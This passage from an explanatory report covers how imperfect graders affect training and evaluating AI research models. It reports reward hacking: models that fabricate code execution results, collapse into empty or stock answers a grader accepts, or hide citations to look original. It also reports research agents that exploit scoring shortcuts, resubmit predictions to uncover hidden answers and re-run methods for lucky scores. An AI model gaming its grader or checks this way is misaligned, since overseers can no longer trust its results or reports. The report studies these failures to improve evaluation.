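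Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on simple programming problems and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of attempts. Without errors, the model's average score was 0.890. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the score stayed within 1 percentage point of that, though the uncertainty at 20% allows for a loss of nearly 3 points. The score was about 2 points below the error-free result at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%.

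Reversing the scores of a whole group is a mild error because it only flips the sign of every advantage in the group. If this happens to a share e of groups, the average update is 1 − 2e times the original, so its direction is still right if e is below one half. Reversing the scores of individual attempts did more harm. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group errors and 0.900 for no errors. Whole-group errors are also unusually harmless when successes are rare. With all-or-nothing scoring, a group of sixteen failures becomes sixteen passes, and the model still learns nothing from the group because all the scores are equal.

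The bigger obstacle to applying these results to research is that success was common in the experiments. The model that Plesner and colleagues trained scored 0.487 before training. If a grader randomly reverses 20% of its verdicts, 80% of the attempts it accepts are correct when half of all attempts succeed, but only 0.4% are correct when one in 1,000 succeeds. In the survey by Gupta and Joshi, the closest case to a rare success is an experiment by Lv and colleagues. Their model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the mathematics set although the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, nearly as high as the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. However, its initial success rate was about 50 times that of the running example, and a different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

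### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

If the 5% of failures that pass are always the same kind, such as proposals with a confident summary and tidy tables, the hit rate, false-positive rate and precision stay the same. But these polished failures now always score 1, while a true success scores 0.9 on average, and the polished failures start out 50 times as common.

Under the formula for the best possible trained model, with the penalty strength β at 0.1, training with random errors would raise the share of true successes from 0.1% to 83%. With the polished failures, training would raise that share to only 0.7%, and the polished failures would make up 99% of the model's output. Even if the grader never rejected a success, the share of successes would reach only 2%. So training makes convincing failures more common, provided that they have something in common that the model can learn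 to produce.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. With an accurate grader, both models went from about 20% to 90% correct. They then altered the grader to also accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but its accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the result of running it, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

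The difference depends on how much better or worse than average the answers containing the phrase were, as scored by the true grader before training. Rewarding a common phrase caused collapse if those answers were worse than average and a plateau if they were better. A rare phrase found in worse-than-average answers usually disappeared and did no harm.

A grader's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed training. One grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one on either side. Another accepted them on only one side. It made fewer errors at the start, but training turned out worse, probably because the model learned to be wrong in that direction. Rejecting successes was much less harmful. When the grader rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

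Models also find such loopholes when no researcher has planted them. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run, graded by a language model, in which 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the grader accepted.

But a scoring error that persists throughout training does not necessarily spread. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 programming tasks, scoring its programs with either the original tests, about three per task, or a larger set of about a hundred. The original tests accept the same wrong programs every time. They inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, and nearly half of the 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. Yet the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks, and the share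 of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 training steps. These programs looked like ordinary attempts to solve the tasks, and the model already wrote such programs before this training. It apparently found no general trick for getting wrong programs past the tests, at least at this small scale.

Research graders probably resemble the judges that accept empty answers more than they resemble these tests. A model can use a confident tone and a professional layout in any proposal, whereas a bug that slips past three tests on one task doesn't help it on the next. In a related case, Gupta and Joshi report that rephrasing a model's answers removed 43% of the reward it had gained from training against a grader of reasoning steps.

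### Wrong answer keys

A grader can also be wrong because its answer key is wrong. Earlier work found that models trained entirely on incorrect answers still improved a great deal. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked one such set of answers and found that 16% of the "incorrect" ones were right. After removing these, they trained a mathematics model on only wrong answers. It was 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the same model trained on correct answers, and about as accurate as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

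Smaller shares of wrong answers do less harm. The loss was 1.5 points when 10% were wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer and found little loss in most settings when up to 30% were replaced. Above that, tolerance varied, and one model tolerated 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science, but its performance on graph problems fell at 50%.

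Another result from Zhu and Kang is more worrying for an evaluator looking for hidden ability. After training on wrong answers, the model did better than its base model when given one attempt, but up to 6.1% worse when given several. Training with a bad grader can therefore suppress rare successes that the base model still produces. An evaluator should keep a copy of the base model and test it too.

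### Limits of correcting for known errors

If the error rates are known, training can allow for them. Cai and colleagues adjust the rewards using separate rates for wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, which helped in their experiments. But the adjustment assumes that errors do not depend on the particular question or answer, and Zhu and Kang found no significant benefit when the errors did. The adjustment also doesn't identify which 90 of the 5,085 accepted attempts are real successes.

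Using an accurate grader on some training steps is a stronger remedy. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using the true grader on one step in ten was enough to overcome most of a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. For research, that could mean grading half of the training data by expert review or experiment, which may cost more than the cheap grader saves.

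Error rates also vary with the model and the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a grader working without reference answers caught 68% of the errors of weak models but only 17% of those of strong ones. It rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. These figures come from different subsets of the data, but a grader with both faults would accept 83% of failures and 51% of successes. J would be −0.32, and training would favour failure even if the errors were random. The survey recommends measuring both error rates on the model's own output at the start and end of training.

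### Why more attempts can make the pick worse

An evaluator can skip training, have the model make many attempts, and keep one that the grader accepts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of this approach, drew 10,000 attempts at each problem in a mathematics set and found that the model solved many of the problems only occasionally. Picking the most common answer needs no grader, but it misses these solutions because they are rare.

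Making more attempts does not solve the problem when the grader is imperfect. If the evaluator stops at the first accepted attempt, the probability that it is a true success equals the grader's precision, however many attempts she was prepared to make. In the running example, she stops after about 20 attempts on average, and the accepted attempt is a failure 98% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that false positives therefore impose a limit on accuracy that a larger computing budget cannot raise.

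They also found that the best number of attempts was often below 10 when wrong answers were penalized. For example, a model might solve each of 50 easy problems half the time and each of 50 hard ones once in 1,000 attempts, with the same grader as before. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and giving no answer earns nothing. Allowing up to four attempts per problem yields about 32 points, allowing 20 yields 13, and allowing 100 yields −3. The score falls because most of the easy problems already have an answer after four attempts, and further attempts mainly add wrong answers to the hard problems that the grader mistakenly accepts.

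The same thing happens if the evaluator picks the highest-scoring attempt. Suppose every true success outscores every ordinary failure, but one attempt in 10,000 is a failure that outscores every true success. With 1,000 attempts, the top-scoring one is a true success 57% of the time. With 2,500 attempts, this rises to 72% because the attempts are more likely to include a success. With 10,000 attempts it drops to 37%, and with 50,000 it is below 1%.

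### Whether research can be graded

How much these problems affect research depends on what is available to check it. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" work by whether a measured quantity improved. In "normal science", they also have to interpret results and judge whether an experiment was worth doing, but they can run new experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, experiments and mathematics don't help much, so people have to rely on thinking about it. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

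He is hopeful about the first two kinds because people have evaluated them fairly well in the past, and he thinks much alignment research is normal science. The precision calculation gives one reason to agree. A persuasive write-up can fool three reviewers at once, but it can't change the result when someone else repeats the experiment. A new experiment is therefore closer to an independent grader than another reader is.

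Carlsmith also points out that people evaluate the source of a piece of work as well as the work itself. They usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to get things right, but such evidence is harder to get for an AI system. A check that is good enough for human work may therefore be too weak for a model's. He hopes that AI systems can do a great deal of empirical research before they take on conceptual research, including experiments on better ways to evaluate conceptual work.

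A commenter on the essay objected that normal science depends on conceptual insight too. The commenter had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters (chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells) take to be reabsorbed, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments behind these figures would confirm both. The commenter's explanation is that the shorter figure is really the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between the cells, which someone has to think of before anyone can test it.

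Carlsmith's categories can accommodate this example, because they depend on how people can evaluate an idea once they have it, and this idea seems testable. But the commenter also asked how anyone would know that a trained model was not missing insights all the time. If a model points out something that an analysis is missing, people can usually check it, but they can't check a reply that nothing is missing.

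Checking the model's accepted ideas more carefully measures only precision, so it can't detect ideas that the model never had or the grader rejected. Evaluators can partly measure these misses by using questions whose answers are already known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on completed research projects that are too recent to be in their training data. An evaluator could count how many of the human researchers' insights a model finds. This would show whether the model misses more than people do, which another participant in the discussion proposed as a reasonable standard. It would not reveal insights that everyone has missed.

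Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic than Carlsmith about relying on human judgement. They argue that training a model on human approval concentrates its mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Models may also make mistakes that no human would, such as giving a file a name that reveals a secret test to the system being tested. And errors can be shared across a body of work. If ten papers seem to show that a system is safe but all rely on the same mistaken assumption, together they provide little more evidence than one paper would.

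This is the "fools every grader" column of the table again, with papers in place of graders. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and it doesn't estimate how common such errors are. It also concedes that science has often recovered from bad judgement. For example, physicists long believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. The paper's concern is that in alignment research, the correction may come only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. An evaluator testing for research ability can usually make a mistake and try again without serious harm, but a second try with the same reviewers would repeat the same mistakes.

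### Whether checking is easier than producing

A common reply is that checking work is easier than producing it, so graders can keep up with the models they grade. *Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Three models wrote solutions to very difficult mathematics problems, then checked their own solutions step by step. On nearly all problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly, according to human annotators.

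But that is a low bar. A checker that approved every step would be right only when the step was correct, so its score would equal the score for writing the steps. To do better, a model only has to reject more incorrect steps than correct ones.

Other evidence points the other way. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had models grade answers from weaker and stronger models. Graders accepted more wrong answers from the strong models, which made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot. Zhang also found that two leading models were poor at recognizing their own wrong programs when those programs had passed the tests. Two models are too few to generalize from, but these failures matter most for a second grader, because the first has already removed the obvious ones.

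Grading may be too inaccurate even when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. In the running example, the model succeeds 0.1% of the time and its grader is right 95% of the time, so checking is far easier than producing, but 98% of what the grader accepts is wrong. The grader's false positive rate, on the kind of failures this particular model produces, has to be lower than the model's success rate. That may be achievable where an experiment or a formal proof can settle the matter, but nobody has shown a grader that comes close for choosing a research direction.

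## Choosing research tasks and graders

An evaluator can't choose a research task without also choosing how to grade it. If the task is to make a program faster, she can time the program. If it is to find a promising direction for a whole field, she needs a less direct method. She has four main options:

| What the grader uses | Cost | Likely errors | What a pass shows | What a fail shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
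| A measurable result | Computing for every attempt, and expert time to build the test | Shortcuts and lucky runs | The number improved on this data | This attempt did not improve the number |
| A hidden published answer | A few model calls per attempt | Leaked answers, and rejection of valid alternatives | The model can reach a known solution, or remembers it | Very little, since another solution may be as good |
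| Expert review | Minutes to days of specialist time | Disagreement between reviewers, and persuasive writing | Experts find the work convincing | The work fell below these reviewers' standard |
| A learned judge of promise | Data and training at the start, then very little | A preference for popular topics and familiar styles | The idea resembles work that became popular | The idea resembles work that did not |

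### A measurable result

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a research problem with a numerical score. The task is to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker, less accurate one. The score measures how close the strong model comes to the performance it would have reached with correct answers:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak model's result) / (result with correct answers − weak model's result).

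A score of 0 means no improvement over the weak model, and 1 means that training on the weak model's answers worked as well as training on correct ones. On data about which of two chat replies is better, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The models they trained were small, so each training run took less than two hours and the agents could try many ideas.

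The researchers had also built mathematics and coding versions of the task, but they did not let the agents optimize on them, because the agents found ways to score well without solving the research problem. In mathematics, the most frequent answer to a question was often the correct one. In coding, the agents worked out which programs came from the same model and which models tended to be right. They also ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents could also change one prediction at a time and resubmit, since a higher score revealed the hidden answer. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks.

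The mathematics and coding shortcuts also worked on somewhat different data, so testing a method on such data, a common way to detect shortcuts, would not have exposed them. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. When they moved two of the agents' methods from chat data to mathematics and coding, one worked on both and the other failed on coding. They also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which could be noise, though they suspect they applied the method poorly. The agents can clearly improve a measured result, but there is less evidence that their methods are useful elsewhere.

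*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes how an Anthropic experiment with ten alignment failures made shortcuts harder. The agents never saw the test questions and had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Their score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. To test whether the improvement carried over, the experiment also used a benchmark the agents did not know about, and for all ten failures the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on it. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

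The monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had re-run the same method hoping for a luckier score. Luck also matters when nobody cheats, because the winning score was the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison with 28 human researchers as a direct contest, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

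Their scoring also shows how a grader can miss a side effect. It disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities, but it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, even though they all made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

In both experiments, people chose the question and the way to measure progress, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model can do that part of research. Wen and colleagues suggest that trying a variety of approaches may make good taste in ideas unnecessary. That is plausible when a training run takes two hours, but much less so when each experiment takes a month.

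### A hidden published answer

When research has no convenient score, an evaluator can give the model a problem that researchers have already solved and compare its proposal with their solution. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One model turned each paper's abstract into a problem statement that left out the solution. Another proposed a method without searching the internet and revised it in response to criticism. A judge model then decided whether the proposal would solve the problem and whether it matched the published method. By the judge model's assessment, the best system solved more than 70% of the problems but matched the published method on at most 19%.

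The proposals that were judged successful but don't match the published method could be good alternatives or convincing failures, and neither figure shows how many are of each kind. The success rate also depends heavily on the judge. With a different judge model, it rose from 74% to 84% for the best system and from 35% to 50% for a weaker one, while the best system's rate of matching the published method fell only from 19% to 18%.

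Mishra and colleagues describe three problems that show what matching the published answer can and can't measure. One was how a memory system could store tree-like data without distorting it. The published answer used hyperbolic geometry, a kind of curved space that suits branching structures, and two models independently proposed the same approach. Another was how a network running on a small device could reliably estimate its own uncertainty. The published answer used a mechanism from neuroscience, whereas the models proposed established statistical methods. Mishra and colleagues consider these methods technically sound, but a strict comparison would mark them wrong.

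The last problem was to speed up AI agents that carry out one step after another. The paper's solution, borrowed from processor design, was to start on a likely next step before knowing whether it would be needed. The models suggested standard improvements, such as storing earlier results for reuse, which the researchers thought missed the main insight. So the strict comparison would give these proposals the same failing score as the statistical methods, although only these proposals deserved to fail.

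A match is not conclusive either, because the model may have seen the answer during training. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 2025 papers may have been online before the models' training data ended. The problem statement can also give the answer away. Most systems' statements averaged about 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 for how much of the solution they revealed, so some hints may have remained.

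The evaluator also has to decide how closely a proposal must match the target paper. *Priced Guidance* (2026) uses two standards. A proposal meets the looser one if it has the same research direction and type of contribution as the target paper. To meet the stricter one, it must also include the target paper's central object and the mechanism that makes it work. One proposal met the stricter standard by describing a shared library of skills for AI systems with a formal scheme for organizing them, although it used a different name and left out where the skills came from.

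By default, the study asks for three judgements under the stricter standard and passes a proposal if at least one is favourable. If each judgement wrongly accepted 5% of non-matching proposals, independently of the others, 14% of those proposals would pass. The study reduces the effect of these errors by giving a lower score to a proposal that only some of the judgements accept.

*HindSight* (2026) avoids tying the answer to a single paper. It restricts a model to literature from before a certain date and compares the model's ideas with everything published later. Ideas that resemble influential later papers score well. An idea that resembles no later paper scores zero even if it is excellent, and an evaluator looking for hidden research ability would especially want to find excellent ideas that nobody else has had.

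Among 200 ideas, those that a judge model rated as more novel were less likely to match later work, with a correlation of −0.29. *HindSight* takes this as evidence that judge models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be right, but the correlation would also be negative if the more novel ideas were good but ahead of their field. A hidden answer is therefore better for confirming that a model has an ability than for ruling it out, provided the answer has not leaked.

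### Expert review

Experts can recognize a valid alternative to the published answer, at least if they have enough time. Mishra and colleagues also asked 20 AI researchers to compare models' proposals with published solutions, without telling them which was which. The study used newer problems, from ICLR 2026, to reduce the risk of leaks. When the experts had a preference, they judged the model's proposal the better solution 73.5% of the time and the more original one 65.2% of the time. They saw no clear difference in feasibility.

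This is only weak evidence that models outperform researchers who publish conference papers, because each expert spent just three or four minutes on a problem and nobody carried out the models' proposals. The experts also disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.24 overall and only 0.16 on which proposal better solved the problem.

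Experts who saw finished research were much less impressed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, another leading conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments to produce a complete paper. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper. The agents could not have found the answers online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

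The agents ran hundreds of experiments, fixed nearly all the technical problems they met, and wrote two complete papers. The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer complained that the agent had concluded that no signal could work after a few had failed. The agents' early ideas were reasonable and similar to the original researchers' ideas. But the agents abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and both agents spent less than half of their model budget. An expert who read only the initial proposals might well have concluded that the agents were good researchers.

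The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. However, some of the failures are easy to verify, such as both papers exceeding the conference's nine-page limit. The researchers also repeated one project with a different model and different agent software and saw similar failures, although this agent used up its model budget in just over two days.

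For an evaluator looking for rare successes, the study's small number of attempts is a bigger limitation than any bias. Each question had one main attempt, apart from pilot runs and the repeat. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would fail twice in a row 81% of the time. The study is good evidence of what an agent usually does, but it can't show the best result an agent would get in a thousand attempts.

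Blind conference review hides who did the work from reviewers, but it is unreliable in other ways. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If reviewers accept one poor paper in ten, a developer who submits 20 poor papers has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Readers therefore need to know how many papers the developer submitted to interpret a success. This number is public for AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes whole papers. One of its three submitted manuscripts scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop.

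### A learned judge of promise

Experts don't have time to review thousands of proposals, so some researchers train a model to predict which ideas will matter. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations to measure importance. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had many more citations. They used reinforcement learning to train models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts.

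A model had to choose correctly with the papers in both orders, as in Trehan and Chopra's test, so guessing would score 25%. Training raised a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general model. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers published after its training data ended. Training also improved its accuracy on papers matched by author and institution or by topic, which suggests that it had learned more than who is famous and which subjects are popular.

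An accuracy of 83% on pairs is less impressive when good work is rare. Suppose the judge ranks the thousand proposals from the start of this report, and the excellent one beats each ordinary one 83% of the time. About 170 ordinary proposals would still rank above it. An expert reading down the list, one proposal each weekday afternoon, would take about 34 weeks to reach it, compared with about 100 weeks in a random order.

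The judge might also do worse on proposals than on abstracts, which usually report how well an idea worked. In an informal test, researchers ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. Leading models from late 2025 could not predict the ranking from each paper's core idea, and a longer summary of the method helped little. One model did considerably better with the full introduction and methods sections, which often discuss the results. This test doesn't directly contradict the larger study, because it was small and its papers were more alike than most pairs in that study. But predicting the reception of a finished paper is probably easier than predicting the value of a plan.

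Citations are also an imperfect measure of value. They depend partly on how many people need the work, so a convenient dataset may get thousands of citations while a correct proof in a small field gets ten. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first, so a judge trained on early citation counts would learn to reject some of the work that an evaluator most wants to find.

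Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge as a reward to train a model to propose follow-up ideas to recent papers. Each idea's score was how often the judge picked it over others in the same group. Three other language models compared the trained model's ideas with the untrained model's, and a majority of the three picked the trained model's idea 81.5% of the time.

However, the trained model's ideas still won 73.0% of the time with a judge that had no citation training. That judge had picked the more cited paper in only 58.1% of pairs. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on what the judge had learned from citations. The training may have taught the model to write ideas that language models rate highly, whether or not the ideas are good. Carrying out some of the ideas would help settle this, but nobody has done so.

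### Polished writing and late evidence

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 43 experts carried out randomly assigned research ideas from people and models, and reviewers scored the ideas before and after. The models' ideas scored higher at first, but their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This removed their lead, and the human ideas ended up ahead on many measures.

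Some graders penalize careful writing. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that a judge that reads only the final text can't tell whether the writer checked a claim against earlier work. In a pilot experiment, the judge treated a citation as a sign that an idea was unoriginal. Letting the judge search the literature did not remove the problem. A model trained against such a judge could raise its score by hiding the work it built on.

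The longer evaluators wait for better evidence of an idea's value, the more likely the idea is to leak into a model's training data. A ten-year-old paper has a well-established reputation, but every current model has probably been trained on text about it. An experiment that a laboratory finished last week is very unlikely to have leaked, but nobody knows yet whether it will matter. The recently completed projects that Bowkis and colleagues suggest are probably the best compromise, because the evaluator at least knows whether the idea worked. Laboratories also have plenty of failed projects that they will never publish. Wen and colleagues note that automated researchers record every failed attempt, so their logs are a useful source of failed ideas.

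It makes sense for an evaluator with a fixed budget to combine methods. A measured result can eliminate most attempts cheaply, a repeat on new data can catch shortcuts and lucky runs, and experts can spend days reviewing the few that remain. A learned judge is useful for deciding what to test first, as long as she also tests a random sample of the ideas it ranks low to see whether it is rejecting good ones.

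### Testing a grader with planted work

Before relying on any grader, the evaluator should test it on work whose quality she already knows. Most existing tests measure only one kind of error. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents submit drafts for AI review, and over fifteen rounds of revision the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The final papers were bad, so withholding acceptance from them was correct, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Ruling out that possibility would have required testing the reviewer on good papers too.

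*ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each containing one deliberate error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best reviewer mentioned the error in 27% of them. If it accepted every paper in which it missed the error, it would accept 73% of flawed papers. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, filtering with this reviewer would raise the share of good work from 0.10% to only 0.14%.

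Planted errors have to be subtle enough to be informative. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes inserting 100 errors into ten psychology papers. AI models found the first set so easily that the test was useless. The harder errors included deletions as well as inserted mistakes. One deleted sentence had explained how the researchers calculated their main measure. According to the paper, this test does not measure false alarms.

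*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured how often AI reviewers raise false complaints. It gave them 15 unaltered papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and a panel checked every problem they raised. For most reviewers, the panel judged less than 10% of complaints clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were far less reliable. For the leading systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The panel considered most of the other complaints correct or at least debatable, so good published papers evidently contain real flaws. A grader that rejects any paper with a flaw will therefore reject a lot of good research.

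A fuller test would measure both the hit rate and the false-positive rate, under the conditions in which the evaluator will use the grader:

1. **Collect good work that the grader can't have seen.** Unpublished projects that succeeded are the best source. The evaluator should rewrite them in the style and format of the model under test, so that the grader can't recognize them as human work.

2. **Create bad work that is hard to reject.** Projects that looked promising and failed are ideal. The evaluator can also take good work and introduce a single fatal flaw. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples, such as strengthening a claim beyond the evidence, reversing the direction of an effect, or changing a method so that researchers test a model on the same data they trained it on.

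3. **Mix them at a realistic rarity.** For an automatic grader facing one success in 1,000, the evaluator might hide 30 good proposals and some deliberately flawed ones among 30,000 of the model's own. Reviewers who expect half the work to be good may be more generous than reviewers who have just read 200 failures, and a grader that selects the best of a batch depends directly on what else is in it. Experts can't read 30,000 proposals, which would take one person over a century at one per afternoon. But if they will see only what an automatic grader accepts, and half of that is good, half of their test pile should be good too.

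4. **Count both kinds of error, and check the surprises.** Suppose the grader accepts 27 of the 30 planted successes. Its hit rate is 90%, though with so few examples the true figure could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. Suppose it also accepts 57 of the model's own proposals. The evaluator can't assume that these are all mistakes, because at one success in 1,000 the model should have produced about 30 good proposals itself. Experts need to read all 57. If 27 are good, the false-positive rate is 0.1%, about half of what it seemed to be, and the grader's precision is 47%. The evaluator would also have found 27 good proposals by the model, which is direct evidence of the ability she is looking for.

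5. **Improve the writing of the bad work and test it again.** A model can make the flawed proposals more confident and better organized without changing their substance. If the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1% as a result, precision falls from 47% to 8%, and training against this grader would teach the model to write that way.

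## Sampling many attempts, before and after training

Once the evaluator has a task and a tested grader, she can let the model attempt each problem many times and see whether it ever succeeds. Doing this before and after reinforcement learning also shows what the training changed. Researchers have often made this comparison, mostly on mathematics, and they disagree about whether training does anything beyond sharpening.

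### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at a problem and note whether any of them succeeded. But that gives only a yes or a no, and the answer may change if she repeats the test. The standard method is to make a larger number of attempts, n, count the successes, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain no success.

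Suppose 2 attempts out of 200 succeed. Then pass@1 is 2/200, or 1%. Pass@100 is the chance that 100 attempts drawn at random from the 200 include at least one success. The chance that the draw misses the first success is 100/200, and the chance that it also misses the second is then 99/199. Multiplying these gives about 25%, so pass@100 is about 75%.

Putting the observed rate of 1% into the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, would give 63% instead. That shortcut gives too low a result on average, because an overestimate of p raises the result less than an equal underestimate lowers it. The estimator above is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but a single estimate can still be far off. After 2 successes in 200 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be between 0.12% and 3.6%, so pass@100 could be anywhere from 11% to 97%.

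The estimate for each problem is roughest when k equals n, because it is then 1 if the model succeeded at all and 0 otherwise. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each of their curves, so the last point on a curve can depend on whether a single attempt at a problem happened to succeed. A model that solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

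### Reading two crossing curves

Suppose a base model can solve 80 of 100 problems, each in 5% of its attempts. After training, it can solve only 60 of them, but each in 50% of its attempts.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 30% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 27 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 60% |

The trained model is the better choice for getting a single answer. But sampling from the base model is a better way to find out what the model can do at all, if there is a reliable grader and enough compute for more than about 27 attempts.

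The curves give totals, so they do not show which problems changed. Training may have lost 20 problems and gained none, or lost 35 and gained 15 that the base model never solved, since both would result in 60%. "Lost" here means only that the success rate on a problem has become too low to show up in 100 attempts.

### The evidence for sharpening

In the best-known comparison, Yue and colleagues tested base models against versions of the same models trained with RLVR. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a mathematics version of Qwen2.5, and Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled up to 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the smaller sets of competition problems. They also tested models for programming and for mathematics with images.

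The base models generally caught up with the trained ones after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per question. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a competition for school students, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 out of 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve.

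The amount of training mattered too. In a separate experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it at several points on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

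The first 150 steps more than doubled pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 raised pass@1 by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new problems, and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Much of the later training seems to have fitted the model to the particular problems in the training set. Stopping at step 150 would have kept most of the gain in pass@1 while avoiding most of the drop in pass@256.

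Smaller studies support the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but it was already right in 23.5% of single attempts at them, so these abilities were hardly hidden. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, agrees in a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

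Yue and colleagues also asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(word t | the problem and all earlier words)).

The sum runs over all T words. A perplexity of 2 means that the model typically gave each word a probability of one half. For two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning.

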